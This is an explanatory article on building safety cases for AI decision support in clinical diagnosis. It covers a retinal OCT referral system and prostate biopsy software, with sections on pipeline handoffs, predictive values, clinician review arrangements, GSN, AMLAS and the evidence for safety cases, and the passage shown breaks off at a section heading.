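# Safety cases for AI decision support in clinical diagnosis with human oversight

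## The diagnostic pipeline, its handoffs and the idea of a safety case

AI decision support in clinical diagnosis is software that analyses a medical image, such as an eye scan or a tissue slide, and offers a clinician a diagnosis, a grade or a referral. In much of this software, an image-analysis model turns the image into findings and a further step turns the findings into a recommendation. A clinician, such as a doctor, optometrist or pathologist, then reviews the recommendation and decides what happens to the patient. *A deployment safety case for AI-assisted prostate cancer diagnosis* (Jia, Verrill and colleagues, 2025) points out that most of the deep-learning tools that regulators have approved leave the final decision to a clinician.

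A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting. Engineers have written safety cases for reactors, railways and military aircraft for decades. Writing one for a diagnostic system is difficult because safety depends partly on a human reviewer. The reviewer may be tired or rushed, and can correct an error only if some trace of it is still visible when they receive the patient's data. The argument therefore has to cover what happens to that data from the scanner onwards.

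### One patient, two networks

*Clinically applicable deep learning for diagnosis and referral in retinal disease* (De Fauw, Ledsam and colleagues, 2018) describes a two-stage system that the AI company DeepMind built with Moorfields Eye Hospital in London. The system analyses optical coherence tomography (OCT) scans. OCT resembles ultrasound but measures reflected near-infrared light, and it produces a three-dimensional picture of the retina at a resolution of about five thousandths of a millimetre. Expert clinicians at Moorfields already used these scans, together with the patient's history, to triage people with disease of the macula, the central part of the retina that gives sharp colour vision.

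One patient in the paper, a 72-year-old man, could read 38 letters on a research eye chart with his left eye, where normal sight is about 85. He had "wet" age-related macular degeneration, in which new blood vessels grow from the layer beneath the retina and leak. Without urgent treatment, the loss of sight is permanent. The researchers ran the system on stored scans, so the first two stages actually took place in his case, while the clinician's part describes how the design is meant to work.

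His scan goes first to a segmentation network, which gives every voxel (a pixel in three dimensions) one of 15 labels. Some labels are for anatomy, some are for disease, such as fluid within or under the retina, and three are for faults in the image, such as the gap left by a blink. Ophthalmologists made the training data by outlining tissues by hand on roughly three slices in each of 877 scans. The man's tissue map shows a patch where the new vessels have pushed up the retina's pigment layer, with fluid around its lower edge, a sign that the vessels are still leaking.

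Parts of a scan can be ambiguous even to an expert, so the developers trained five copies of the segmentation network. Each copy was trained from different random starting weights, with the training scans in a different order, and produces its own map. The five maps agree where the image is clear but may differ where it is ambiguous.

The classification network takes the tissue map as input rather than the scan itself. The map is reduced from 128 slices to 43 so that the network fits into the memory of a graphics processor. The network was trained on the maps of 14,884 scans with known diagnoses and referral decisions. There are also five copies of this network, and each processes all five maps, so one scan yields 25 sets of probabilities, which the system averages. The result is 14 probabilities, one for each of four referral urgencies and one for each of ten findings that may occur together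 in one eye. The most urgent condition in the eye determines the referral.

| Referral | What puts a patient there |
|---|---|
| Urgent | New vessels growing from beneath the retina, whatever the cause |
| Semi-urgent | Swelling of the macula that needs referral, for example from diabetes or a blocked retinal vein |
| Routine | All other disease, from an uncomplicated build-up of fluid under the retina to rare conditions |
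| Observation only | None of the above |

Before giving its recommendation, the system also multiplies the four referral probabilities by scaling factors, which the developers tuned using a table of penalties for wrong referrals. For a patient with new vessels, the penalty is roughly the number of weeks of treatment time lost through the mistake. It reaches the maximum of 100 if the patient goes to "observation only", because nobody would call the patient back. Referring a patient too urgently carries a smaller penalty than not referring urgently enough. The recommendation therefore includes a judgement about which mistakes are worse, and a clinician would be slightly wrong to read it as only a description of the eye.

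The clinician opens a viewer that shows the suggested referral, the probabilities, a thickness map for each of ten tissue types, and any slice of the scan next to its coloured labels. The clinician can switch between the five versions. For the man with the failing left eye, the most urgent diagnosis shown is new vessel growth, and the suggested referral is an urgent one to an ophthalmologist.

De Fauw and colleagues also built a single network that goes from scan to referral in one step. They preferred two stages because a new make of scanner requires retraining only the first network, and because the clinician can inspect the map passed between the stages.

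### Four places where something can go missing

A handoff is a point where one stage passes its output to the next. The retinal system and a system for tissue slides each have four handoffs, but the tissue-slide system has a laboratory in place of the scanner.

1. Scanner or laboratory to image analysis: an unfamiliar scanner, a cloudy eye or a blink can change the image so much that the network mislabels ordinary anatomy, and in a laboratory a slide can end up under the wrong patient's name.
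2. Image analysis to recommendation: the map holds a single label per voxel, so whatever the 15 labels cannot express never reaches the second network, while a wrong label looks exactly like a right one.
3. Recommendation to clinician: a firm-looking "routine" gives no hint that the patient's age, history and eyesight played no part in it, since the networks worked from the scan alone.
4. Clinician's decision to patient care: a correct decision protects nobody if the referral letter goes astray or the appointment comes after the sight has gone.

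Errors carry over from one handoff to the next. In one case in the paper, cloudiness in the eye weakened the signal in part of the scan. Some of the segmentation copies then wrongly marked a partial-thickness hole in the macula, and the output varied between a normal eye and a routine referral. A clinician with the full viewer has a fair chance of catching the error because the scan is visibly poor and the five segmentation maps disagree, but one who receives only the word "routine" in a referral inbox has no chance. Whether anyone can correct errors from the first two handoffs therefore depends on how much information the third passes on.

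Disagreement between the copies is a useful but partial warning. All five learned from the same scans and could all make the same mistake. The viewer would then display five matching maps and no warning.

The first handoff also depends, less obviously, on scan quality. De Fauw and colleagues excluded scans whose signal was too weak to make out the layers of the retina, reasoning that a clinic would usually retake them. That is reasonable for a study, but in use somebody must notice the bad scan and retake it, and a safety case has to name that person.

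### How often an alarm is right

Sensitivity and specificity describe how well a system separates the sick from the healthy. Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that the system flags, and specificity is the share of healthy cases that it leaves unflagged. To judge how likely a flagged case is to have the disease, a clinician needs a different measure, the positive predictive value, which is the share of flagged cases that are diseased.

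Take 1,000 patients of whom 50 have the disease, and a system with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity.

| | Disease | No disease | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 45 | 95 | 140 |
| No alarm | 5 | 855 | 860 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Of the 140 alarms 45 are right, so the positive predictive value is 32%, about a third. The negative predictive value, the share of patients without an alarm who really are healthy, is 855 out of 860, or 99.4%. Both figures depend on how common the disease is:

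positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

In a clinic where a quarter of the patients have the disease, the same system raises 225 true and 75 false alarms per 1,000 patients. Three alarms in four are then right, although the software has not changed. Such a difference in prevalence is realistic. In the main test set of De Fauw and colleagues, 252 of the 997 patients needed urgent referral, because they had all already been sent to an eye hospital. At a high-street optometrist, where most eyes are healthy, the share would be far lower and most alarms could well be false.

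In the table, a clinician who checks only the alarms can weed out the 95 false ones but never sees the five patients the system missed. To find those five, a clinician has to review all 860 cases without an alarm. The system is wrong in only one in 172 of these cases, and people are not good at such dull work.

The network's sensitivity and specificity depend partly on the cut-off, the probability above which its output counts as an alarm. Somebody has to choose this cut-off, and a lower one catches more disease but raises more false alarms. For the yes-or-no diagnoses, De Fauw and colleagues rescaled the network's probability q to p = aq / (aq + (1 − a)(1 − q)), choosing the value of a at which a 50% cut-off gave the best average of sensitivity and specificity on a separate set of scans. Another clinic might want a different balance. Both measures apply only to yes-or-no questions, so assessing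 a four-way referral requires questions such as "urgent, or anything else?", and a system can do well on one such question and worse on another.

### What the clinician's review consists of

"Human oversight" covers arrangements that have little in common beyond the presence, somewhere, of a clinician.

| Arrangement | What happens | Which AI errors the clinician can catch |
|---|---|---|
| Second read | The clinician reaches a judgement first and then sees the AI output | Those that conflict with the first judgement, if the clinician holds to it |
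| Concurrent read | The clinician has the AI output available while making the judgement | Those visible in the image, if the output does not steer the eye away |
| Triage of cases by AI | Software decides which cases a clinician reads first, or reads at all | Late or never, for cases at the bottom of the list |
| AI as one of two readers | Software replaces one of the two people who would each read the image | Those that the remaining human reader does not share |
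| No review | The recommendation goes straight into patient care | None |

In a second read, the clinician forms an independent opinion before seeing the AI's output. The AI then serves as a check on the clinician, and the typical danger is that the clinician drops a correct answer because the AI disagrees. A concurrent read saves time, but the clinician does not form an independent opinion first.

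Regulators in different countries can approve the same product for different reading arrangements. Jia and colleagues study Paige Prostate Detection, software that flags slides of prostate tissue as suspicious for cancer. The US Food and Drug Administration has approved it for second read, while its British and European marks cover both second and concurrent read. In the NHS hospitals in the study, pathologists click an "AI button" on the review screen to see the output, so they can look at it before, during or after forming an opinion. Unless the software enforces the order, the reading arrangement depends on pathologists following it, and a safety case that relies on the arrangement needs evidence that they do.

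The retinal system could fit several rows of the table, depending on how a clinic uses it. Its viewer shows the scan, map and recommendation side by side, which amounts to a concurrent read unless the clinic requires staff to write down an opinion first. If a busy clinic lets patients with an "observation only" recommendation go home without anyone opening the scan, those patients get no review, even though clinicians are still in charge of the clinic as a whole. A missed case does the most harm in this group of patients.

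### Hazards, controls and the argument that joins them

DCB0160, the NHS standard for hospitals that bring in health software, requires a safety case. Jia and colleagues quote its definition of a safety case as a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence, that the system is safe "for a given application in a given operating environment". A retinal network can therefore be called safe only for a particular use in a particular setting.

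A hazard is a state or event that could lead to harm. For the man with the leaking vessels, the hazard would be a recommendation of "observation only". Its causes come earlier in the pipeline (a weak signal, a wrong label, an unlucky cut-off), and the harm comes later, when nobody calls him back and he loses the sight in that eye. Safety engineers express the risk of a hazard as the combined probability and severity of its consequences. A risk control is a measure that makes a hazard less likely or its consequences less severe, such as a quality check that sends a blurred scan back for a retake.

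The clinician's review is also a risk control, so the safety case must show that it works. Nobody would accept a quality check just because it is in the manual; they would ask how many bad scans it stops. The equivalent measure for the review is the share of wrong recommendations reaching the clinician that the clinician corrects.

Safety engineers often draw the argument as a diagram. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) links a claim to its sub-claims, context and evidence. *A Principles-Based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (Porter, Habli and colleagues, 2022) traces GSN to the University of York in the 1990s and its model of reasoning to the philosopher Stephen Toulmin. The goal at the top of the diagram is the claim that the whole argument supports. A strategy explains how the goal breaks down into sub-goals, and the "solutions" at the bottom are references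 to items of evidence. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees* also describes working from one claim down to progressively more detailed arguments and evidence.

For the eye clinic, the top goal might be that the system is safe enough for sorting macular referrals there. The context would name the scanners, the patients and the reading arrangement. The strategy could be to make the argument for each of the four handoffs in turn. One sub-goal would then be that the network labels scans from the clinic's machines as reliably as scans from the machines in the original tests. A report of a test on local scans would support this sub-goal. Without that report, the diagram would clearly show a claim with no evidence beneath it.

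The notation was invented to provide this kind of visibility. Before GSN, authors set out their safety arguments almost entirely in prose, and the results were unclear and hard to follow, according to REF's *The Goal Structuring Notation (GSN)*, an entry on York's work in Britain's national assessment of university research. This is York's own account, but the notation did spread, and the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) is in its third version. A clear diagram does not by itself prove the argument it presents. Porter and colleagues stress that the reasons in such a case are defeasible, meaning that new evidence can overturn them.

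### Where the practice comes from

According to Habli's *Safety Cases*, safety cases began in the nuclear industry in the 1950s, and researchers developed the concepts behind them mostly in the 1990s. Disasters helped the practice spread. After the Piper Alpha oil platform exploded in the North Sea in 1988, Lord Cullen's public inquiry led Britain's offshore industry to adopt safety cases formally. By the time Bishop and Bloomfield wrote *A Methodology for Safety Case Development*, military systems, offshore oil, rail transport and nuclear power all required them.

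Safety cases have a mixed record. The best-known failure involved a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a surveillance aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all fourteen people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but Haddon-Cave (2017), who had led the review of the accident, said in a speech to the nuclear industry that the document had missed obvious risks and that the military regime had slid into "paper safety". The faults he listed include obscure language, a prior assumption that the aircraft was safe and a lack of input from the people who operated it. He wanted the documents renamed "Risk Cases" so that the people writing them would look for danger.

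At least two of those faults could easily recur in a hospital. Clinicians are the operators there, and a safety case written by people who had never watched a pathologist use the AI button would have the same problem as the Nimrod safety case. People could also assume from the start that a product is safe because the regulator has approved it.

### Two questions, two answerers

Jia and colleagues dispute that inference. Approval gives confidence in how the manufacturer developed the product, but it cannot cover every way hospitals will connect and use it, because hospitals differ and no applicant can predict all the variations. The manufacturer establishes whether the product is sound, while the hospital has to establish whether it is safe in its own setting. The law also gives them different duties. The hospital's part of the work is a deployment safety case, which covers one system in one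 hospital's workflow after the product has regulatory approval.

For the retinal system, the manufacturer's evidence would cover how well the networks label tissue and rank urgency on the scanners that the product supports. A hospital would have to check whether it owns one of those scanners and whether the four urgency levels match the appointments it can offer. It would also have to check how common the disease is among its patients, because that affects how many of the alarms will be false. De Fauw and colleagues chose the urgency levels to fit the decisions that Moorfields makes, so a clinic with only two kinds of appointment would have to merge them, and this new step would introduce its own errors.

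Three NHS trusts use the prostate software in the same clinical workflow, but each connects it to its own computer systems in a different way. One of the hospitals did not want the software to have direct access to patients' identities, so it removes the identifying data from each slide before analysis and links the result to the patient again afterwards. This is a sensible privacy measure, but it also creates a way for a result to end up in the wrong patient's record. A manufacturer can foresee mismatches in general, but this way for one to occur exists only in that hospital, and only people who know its systems can find it.

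## How the safety argument is built

A research paper that reports how well a diagnostic system performs already contains much of an argument for using it, but rarely sets that argument out. *Perspectives on Assurance Case Development for Retinal Disease Diagnosis Using Deep Learning* (Picardi and Habli, 2019) does this for the retinal system of De Fauw and colleagues, using an assurance case drawn in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). An assurance case is a more general form of safety case that can also cover performance or usability. Picardi and Habli used only data from the original study, so the gaps in their diagrams are gaps in the published case for the system.

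### The argument inside the retinal paper

Each network has its own diagram. The main claim for the segmentation network is that it produces detailed tissue maps that a human can interpret. One sub-claim is that in the clear parts of a scan, the network's map agrees with the one ophthalmologists drew by hand. Another is that in the ambiguous parts, the copies of the network give different but plausible maps.

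A further sub-claim is that the maps do not depend on the make of scanner. The developers trained the network on 877 scans from a Topcon machine and 152 from a Spectralis. The area under the ROC curve (AUC) for identifying urgent cases was 99.21% on 997 Topcon test scans and 99.93% on 116 Spectralis test scans. The AUC is the chance that a system gives a randomly chosen urgent case a higher score than a randomly chosen non-urgent one, so guessing would give an AUC of 50%.

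These figures concern urgent referral, so they measure the combined output of both networks, but in the diagram they support a claim about the first network's maps. That network could mislabel a fair amount of tissue without changing which patients count as urgent, and the AUC would stay the same. Clinicians who check a recommendation against the map therefore need separate evidence that the map is accurate.

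The diagram also contains a claim that clinicians can readily view the map. A small diamond marks this claim as undeveloped, which in GSN means that its support is still to come. Picardi and Habli say it is unclear how effective the display is, by which they mean how far clinical experts would accept it. This gap matters because the system relies on clinicians to catch its errors.

The main claim for the classification network is that it matches or exceeds experts when it works from tissue maps. This claim rests directly on a comparison with four retina specialists, who had 12 to 21 years of experience, and four optometrists, who had 3 to 15. When the clinicians saw only the scans, the network matched the two best specialists and beat the other six. When they also had photographs of the retina and clinical notes, it matched the best five and beat the other three.

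Picardi and Habli acknowledge that their case does not directly address patient safety. Experts also miss disease, and a network that misses it as often as they do may miss it in different patients.

### Six matters that the test results leave open

Both diagrams have the same structure, which Picardi and Habli turned into a preliminary pattern, a template that other developers could fill in. The pattern contains a performance claim, the evidence for it, and context, which covers the setting, the technology, the benchmark, and the data for training, validation and testing. The table groups training and validation data together because both are used to develop the model. It also adds the development process, which has no box in the preliminary pattern.

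| Matter to justify | In the retinal case | What an assessor could still ask |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical setting | Referrals at Moorfields | Would the results hold at another hospital? |
| Benchmark | Eight clinicians, and final diagnoses from patients' records | Do the eight resemble the people who would otherwise decide, and is matching them good enough? |
| Choice of model | Two networks, with a map between them | Why this design, when clinicians can inspect the output of the first network but not the reasoning of the second? |
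| Development data | Hand-labelled scans for segmentation, and 14,884 scans for classification | Are rare diseases and poor scans well enough represented, and are the labels right? |
| Test data | 997 Topcon and 116 Spectralis scans | Do these patients resemble the ones the clinic will see? |
| Development process | Several copies of each network, trained separately | What else did the developers try, and did the test data stay out of their hands until the end? |

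Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that developers often compare AI with people or machines that nobody formally certified. The resulting argument is that the new system is no worse than the old one. This benchmark is easy to accept without much thought. It may be enough for a clinic whose present service is good, but a clinic that already misses too many urgent cases needs a stricter standard.

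### Assembling the pattern

A safety case starts with a main claim that has blanks for the particulars: {the model} performs as well as {the benchmark} at {the task} in {the clinical setting}. In Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), curly brackets mark the parts to fill in. The test results go below the claim as evidence.

The safety case author then has to justify the links in the argument. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) marks a link with a small black square, a GSN symbol called an assurance claim point, which refers the reader to a separate confidence argument about that link. Keeping this reasoning out of the main diagram makes the diagram easier to follow. For a diagnostic model, five assurance claim points cover the first five rows of the table. The confidence argument for the clinical setting, for example, would explain how the author knows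 that the description of the clinic is complete.

Data need a fuller argument because a network learns its behaviour from examples rather than a written specification. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) divides this argument into two claims, that the requirements for the data are right and that the data meet them. A dataset can meet every requirement and still be bad if the requirements leave out something important, such as images of cloudy eyes.

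The data requirements cover four properties. Relevant data match the equipment and patients in the setting where the model will be used. Complete data cover the conditions that can change an image, for every disease. Accurate data have correct labels, within stated limits. Balanced data contain enough examples of each disease, which is hard to achieve because the most dangerous conditions are often rare. In the paper's worked example, a team building a road-sign detector for Britain has images from Germany. The team has to remove images of signs that British roads do not use, and add synthetic images because too few of the real ones show heavy rain.

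For the segmentation network, one branch of a finished argument might read as follows.

- Claim: on this clinic's scanners, the network labels retinal tissue as accurately as a trained ophthalmologist does by hand.
  - Context: patients referred with macular symptoms, Topcon and Spectralis scanners, and the network's 15 labels.
  - Evidence: a label-by-label comparison of the network's maps with manual maps, on scans that the developers never used.
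  - Confidence in the benchmark: trained ophthalmologists drew the manual maps, and a senior colleague with more than ten years' experience reviewed and edited them.
  - Sub-claim: the data requirements are right.
    - Evidence: a review in which ophthalmologists agree which diseases, scan faults and scanners the data must include.
  - Sub-claim: the data meet the requirements.
    - Evidence: a count of scans for each combination of disease and scanner, and a check on a random sample of labels.

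The retinal study supplies the context and the careful manual maps. Someone would still have to count how many training scans of each disease came from each machine. Only 152 of the training scans came from the Spectralis, so the count could well show a disease for which the network had only a few training scans from that machine.

Picardi, Paterson and colleagues extend the pattern beyond medicine in *Assurance Argument Patterns and Processes for Machine Learning in Safety-Related Systems*. Reusing an argument saves effort, but Paterson and colleagues warn that copying it into the wrong setting can be dangerous. A reused template covers only the problems of earlier systems.

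### Between the networks and after them

Each network could meet its own claim while the system as a whole remained unsafe. The missing part is what happens when the segmentation network passes on a bad map, and what the clinician then does with the recommendation. For a patient who needs urgent referral, the chance of a miss is the sum of two products, where the bar means "given":

P(bad map) × P(wrong recommendation | bad map) × P(clinician does not correct it | both)

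\+ P(sound map) × P(wrong recommendation | sound map) × P(clinician does not correct it | both)

Suppose, purely for illustration, that 1,000 urgent patients pass through the system with these results.

| | Patients | Wrong recommendations | Clinician corrects | Patients missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad map | 50 | 20 | 5 | 15 |
| Sound map | 950 | 19 | 15 | 4 |
| Total | 1,000 | 39 | 20 | 19 |

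The clinician corrects about half of all errors but only a quarter of those caused by a bad map. The clinician can see on the screen that a "routine" recommendation contradicts a map showing new vessels. But if the map omits the vessels, it matches the recommendation, and the clinician has to check the raw scan to find the mistake.

If the manufacturer improves the classification network until it makes no errors on sound maps, wrong recommendations fall from 39 to 20, but missed patients fall only from 19 to 15. The clinician's correction rate drops from 51% to 25%, even though the clinician works exactly as before. A safety case that still used the 51% rate would overstate the protection the clinician provides. Whoever writes the case therefore needs to know which errors clinicians correct as well as how many, and to measure the rate again when the software changes.

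The usual tests do not provide these numbers. Testing the whole pipeline gives the total of 39 errors but not how many began with the map, and only a study with clinicians can measure the number of corrections.

### AMLAS: from a hazard to a model

The data argument is part of AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method from the University of York for building the safety case of a machine-learning component. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) published the first version as guidance, and the 2025 paper by Paterson and colleagues describes the current method's six stages. Each stage has an argument pattern, and developers are meant to work through the stages while they build the model.

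1. Scoping: safety engineers analyse the hazards of the whole system and decide which safety requirements fall to the component.
2. Requirements: the team translates these into measures of performance and robustness that it can test on a model.
3. Data: the team makes the two-part argument described above.
4. Learning: developers record and justify their choices, and select a model from the candidates that pass internal tests.
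5. Verification: people independent of the developers test the model on separate data, with extra weight on difficult cases.
6. Deployment: engineers check that the model still meets its requirements on the real equipment, and plan how to monitor it.

The road-sign example shows why the second stage is a weak spot. The detector must find a stop sign in 95% of the frames taken within 80 metres, report a nonexistent sign in fewer than 1% of frames, and place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position. The team replaces all three requirements with a minimum score of 0.90 on one metric, mean average precision. It must then show that a model with that score meets the original three. In the retinal case, the original requirement might be a limit on the number of patients with leaking vessels who are sent home. An AUC of 99% does not show that this limit is met, because the AUC measures how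 well the model ranks patients across all possible cut-offs and a clinic uses only one.

An example from intensive care shows the method changing a model. Habli and colleagues describe a system that recommends doses of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, for patients with sepsis. A sudden change in dose can itself harm the patient. On stored cases, the original model recommended a change of more than 0.75 micrograms per kilogram per minute between consecutive doses 35% of the time, while clinicians had made such changes 3% of the time. The developers gave the model information about the relative change in dose and added a penalty to its training objective:

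penalty = λ × max(|change in dose| − 0.75, 0)

The penalty is zero for changes up to 0.75 and grows with the excess, and the constant λ sets its weight. After retraining, the figure fell to 8%, an improvement that a developer who looked only at average performance might never have sought. That is still more than twice the clinicians' rate, and a test on stored cases cannot show whether patients would do better.

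AMLAS does not include the work of identifying a component's safety requirements. Its first argument pattern explicitly assumes that somebody has already identified the right ones. When researchers applied the method to the prostate software, deployment revealed hazards that the design-stage analysis had missed. Paterson and colleagues accept that AMLAS needs to be combined with guidance on the wider system, and they list how to define precise safety metrics as one of the open questions.

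### The BIG argument: the clinic as a whole

Habli and colleagues offer such a wider scheme, the BIG argument, short for balanced, integrated and grounded. Its top layer is an ethical argument based on four principles from medical ethics: do good, avoid harm, respect people's autonomy, and share benefits and risks justly. The next layer is a system argument that covers the setting, the hazards and the risk controls. The arguments for individual models form the layer below, and they follow AMLAS when a model has a specific purpose. General-purpose models, such as large language models, have a separate module that the retinal system would not need.

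The connection between the two networks belongs in the system argument. The author could set a limit there on how many urgent patients the whole pipeline may miss, then divide it into requirements for the maps, the recommendations and the clinician's review. The system argument must also cover use outside the intended conditions, for instance when a clinic buys a type of scanner that was not represented in the network's training data.

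The clinician appears in both the system argument and the ethical argument. In the system argument, human oversight is one risk control among others, such as redundancy and monitoring. The ethical argument covers the clinician's freedom to exercise that oversight, since Habli and colleagues hold that losing autonomy makes people less effective as a risk control. They give the example of an organisation whose staff do not feel safe to disagree with the AI. An optometrist who expects trouble for overruling the software may notice an error and still let it through, and improving the display would not prevent this.

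The system argument should also describe how people actually work. In one intensive care example, the written procedure requires a prescription before a nurse gives an intravenous drug. In an emergency, the nurse may give the drug on a doctor's instruction, and the doctor writes the prescription afterwards. Software that requires the prescription first would follow the procedure but delay the drug. An eye clinic will have its own shortcuts, and finding them requires watching its staff at work.

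Under the principle of justice, the ethical argument includes a claim that no group carries only the risks of a system while others receive its benefits. Average accuracy can hide unequal risk. Cataracts, for example, cloud the eye and can degrade a scan, so if the network does worse on cloudy scans, patients with cataracts carry more of the risk.

The BIG argument helps an author see where the missing reasoning should go, but it does not supply the evidence. Its examples include a dressing robot, a wildfire satellite and the sepsis model, but no complete argument for a diagnostic system. Habli and colleagues call urgently for case studies. They also note that engineers struggle to monitor an image classifier in use because they don't have the true answer for comparison. In an eye clinic, the true answer may arrive weeks later, or never if the patient went home.

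### One case for the machine and one for the treatment

*Separating Technological and Clinical Safety Assurance for Medical Devices* (Deevy, de Moraes Machado and colleagues, 2023) proposes splitting a device's safety case into a technological case and a clinical case. Its example is a machine that treats conditions such as uterine fibroids by heating tissue with focused ultrasound. A single case for such a machine becomes unwieldy because patients' bodies respond differently and one machine can serve several treatments. The technological case is the argument that the machine delivers the right energy to the right place, and the clinical case is the argument that this output treats a given condition safely and effectively.

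The clinical case may rely on anything in the technological case, but the technological case must never refer to a clinical one. This lets the manufacturer write one technological case and link several clinical cases to it. If a hospital adds a treatment within the machine's existing capabilities, the technological case does not need to change.

A hospital that deploys diagnostic software could link its deployment safety case to the manufacturer's argument in the same way, so the manufacturer would not have to rewrite that argument for every customer.

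The separation is less clean for diagnosis. Engineers can specify where an ultrasound beam should focus without referring to a particular patient, but the accuracy of a tissue map is always measured on a particular set of eyes and may change with different patients. In the technological case for an image-analysis model, the manufacturer would have to state which patients its figures come from, and the hospital would have to check that its own patients are similar enough. Deevy and colleagues present the idea and the top levels of the arguments, but do not test whether the split helps reviewers find mistakes.

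### Objections, and attempts to test them

Anyone trying to show that a system is safe is prone to confirmation bias, noticing evidence of safety more readily than evidence against it. A GSN diagram may encourage this bias because its author writes the conclusion first and then looks for support. The standard cautionary example is the Nimrod safety case, which assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe.

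One remedy is to record counter-arguments in the safety case, next to the claims they challenge, and keep them there until someone answers them. For example, an objector to the segmentation claim could write that the AUC figures measure referral and do not directly measure tissue labels. The author would then have to produce the label-by-label comparison or withdraw the claim. AMLAS includes some of this approach in its testing guidance, under which verifiers should collect difficult cases in "an adversarial mindset". But an author could choose only weak objections, so someone independent has to look for strong ones.

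Independent review needs reviewers with the authority and skill to reject a case. Sujan and Habli (2021), in *Safety cases for digital health innovations*, list five conditions for a successful safety case regime, taken from an Australian report:

- an established framework for managing hazards;
- a legal duty to make the case to a regulator;
- a competent and independent regulator;
- the involvement of the workforce;
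- a general duty of care on the operator.

They judge that most health systems do not meet these conditions. Picardi and Habli add that developers of new technology often know far more about it than the people who assess it. Lee and colleagues propose that government bodies or accredited third parties validate AI safety cases and that a registry keep the approved versions. Their case study is a system for evaluating government tenders, so it offers little evidence about hospitals.

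Another objection is that the safety case may be written to justify a decision already made. Once a hospital has bought the software and announced a start date, whoever writes it knows which conclusion the management wants. Defenders reply that a safety case is a way of thinking and the document only records it, which is why AMLAS is designed to run alongside development. Actual practice can fall short of this. Sujan and Habli cite a review of safety cases submitted to NHS Digital, which found that many organisations struggled to define what their health software did and how it fitted into local care. Such an organisation can fill in a hazard log, but it will have trouble knowing which hazards to include.

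The most serious objection to safety cases is that nobody has shown conclusively that they reduce harm. Habli and colleagues, who advocate them, concede that industries adopt them on face validity, meaning that the idea looks sensible. Sujan and Habli give two explanations for the lack of proof. The accidents that safety cases are meant to prevent are too rare to provide much statistical evidence, and organisations use safety cases in such varied ways that it is hard to say what a study should test. Medicine has had chances to produce better evidence, because harm to patients is common enough to count. In 2010 the US Food and Drug Administration issued draft guidance recommending safety cases for infusion pumps after many reported incidents, but according to Sujan and Habli nobody had evaluated the effect on adverse events by 2021.

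The closest thing to a test comes from hospital care without AI. Liberati, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *What can Safety Cases offer for patient safety?*, studied a programme in which clinical teams at nine NHS sites wrote safety cases for their own work, such as prescribing for newly admitted patients. They conducted 143 interviews and analysed 13 safety cases. A fourteenth was not produced because the site struggled to carry out the programme.

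Work on the safety cases helped teams identify hazards, including some that had been hidden, and participants valued seeing a whole pathway at once. However, it took skills and time that were in short supply. Among the safety cases that gave a number of hazards, the median was 22 and the range was 5 to 99. The complete documents ran from 14 to 360 pages. This spread may partly reflect differences between the pathways, but it also suggests that the teams had no shared idea of what a finished safety case should contain.

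The teams were supposed to conclude that they had reduced risks to as low as reasonably practicable, but often they could not, because front-line staff had no power to fix the problems they had found. Some teams instead used the safety case to ask senior leaders for money and support, though some hazards were beyond even the board's control. Interviews and documents can show how people used safety cases, but not whether fewer patients came to harm.

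In 2021, Sujan and Habli suggested that health services should, at least in the short term, use safety cases to improve care before making them a regulatory requirement. They continued to argue for the value of safety cases in the NHS in *Changing the patient safety mindset* (2023). Its declaration of interests records that both had been part of the Safer Clinical Systems team, whose programme Liberati and colleagues evaluated. York researchers also developed AMLAS and the BIG argument, so much of the support for these methods comes from the people who designed them. However, Paterson and colleagues cite outside work, including a safety case for a pedestrian emergency braking system, as evidence that others can apply AMLAS.

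A good safety case can make hospital leaders' decisions harder. Leaders in the NHS programme had to choose between fixing hazards identified in a safety case and fixing problems that had already hurt patients. A hospital that adopts diagnostic AI will face the same choice if its safety case shows that results could be assigned to the wrong patient, but this hasn't happened yet. It will have to decide whether to pay for that repair or for fixing the cause of a recent accident.

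## Hazard analysis of a system in use: AI for prostate biopsies

Jia and colleagues identified the risk of a result entering the wrong patient's record by analysing what could go wrong when a working hospital uses Paige Prostate, software that helps pathologists find cancer in biopsies. The analysis was part of a project called ARTICULATE PRO. According to CLP Magazine, the project brought the software into routine use at three NHS trusts (Oxford, North Bristol, and Coventry and Warwickshire). The published analysis covers one of them. One of its seven authors worked for the manufacturer and another had done so during the study, which gave the team inside knowledge of the product but also an interest in the outcome.

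The team mapped the routes of the biopsy and the data, searched both for hazards, estimated each hazard's risk, and assembled the results into a safety argument.

### The route of the biopsy

A clinician takes needle samples from several places in the prostate. In this hospital, the laboratory sets each sample in a block of wax and cuts three thin sections from it at different depths. Two sections go on one glass slide and the third goes on another. The laboratory then stains the slides, and a scanner makes images of them.

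A detection model then classifies each image as suspicious for cancer or not. On a suspicious slide, it marks the single spot most likely to contain cancer, called the focus of interest. The pathologist can also open a tissue map that obscures everything the model classifies as harmless. For other slides, the pathologist sees only a message that the software detected no suspicious tissue.

Only suspicious slides go on to the grading model. It suggests a Gleason score, the usual measure of how aggressive a prostate cancer looks under the microscope, and estimates the length of the tumour. The score is the sum of two grades: the grade of the most common growth pattern and the highest grade among the remaining patterns. In practice, scores range from 6 to 10, and cancers with higher scores usually grow faster.

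Because the grading model runs only on slides that the detection model flags, a cancer that the detection model misses never gets a grade, and a benign slide that it flags may get one. A pathologist who sees both a flag and a grade could easily take the grade as confirmation of the flag, although the slide was graded only because it was flagged.

Pathologists report on each sampled site and then combine these findings into a diagnosis for the whole case, which largely determines whether the patient enters cancer care or goes home. Missing cancer on one slide therefore does little harm if the software has flagged others from the same patient. A miss matters most when the patient has a single small tumour and the software fails to flag the only slide that shows it.

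### The route of the data

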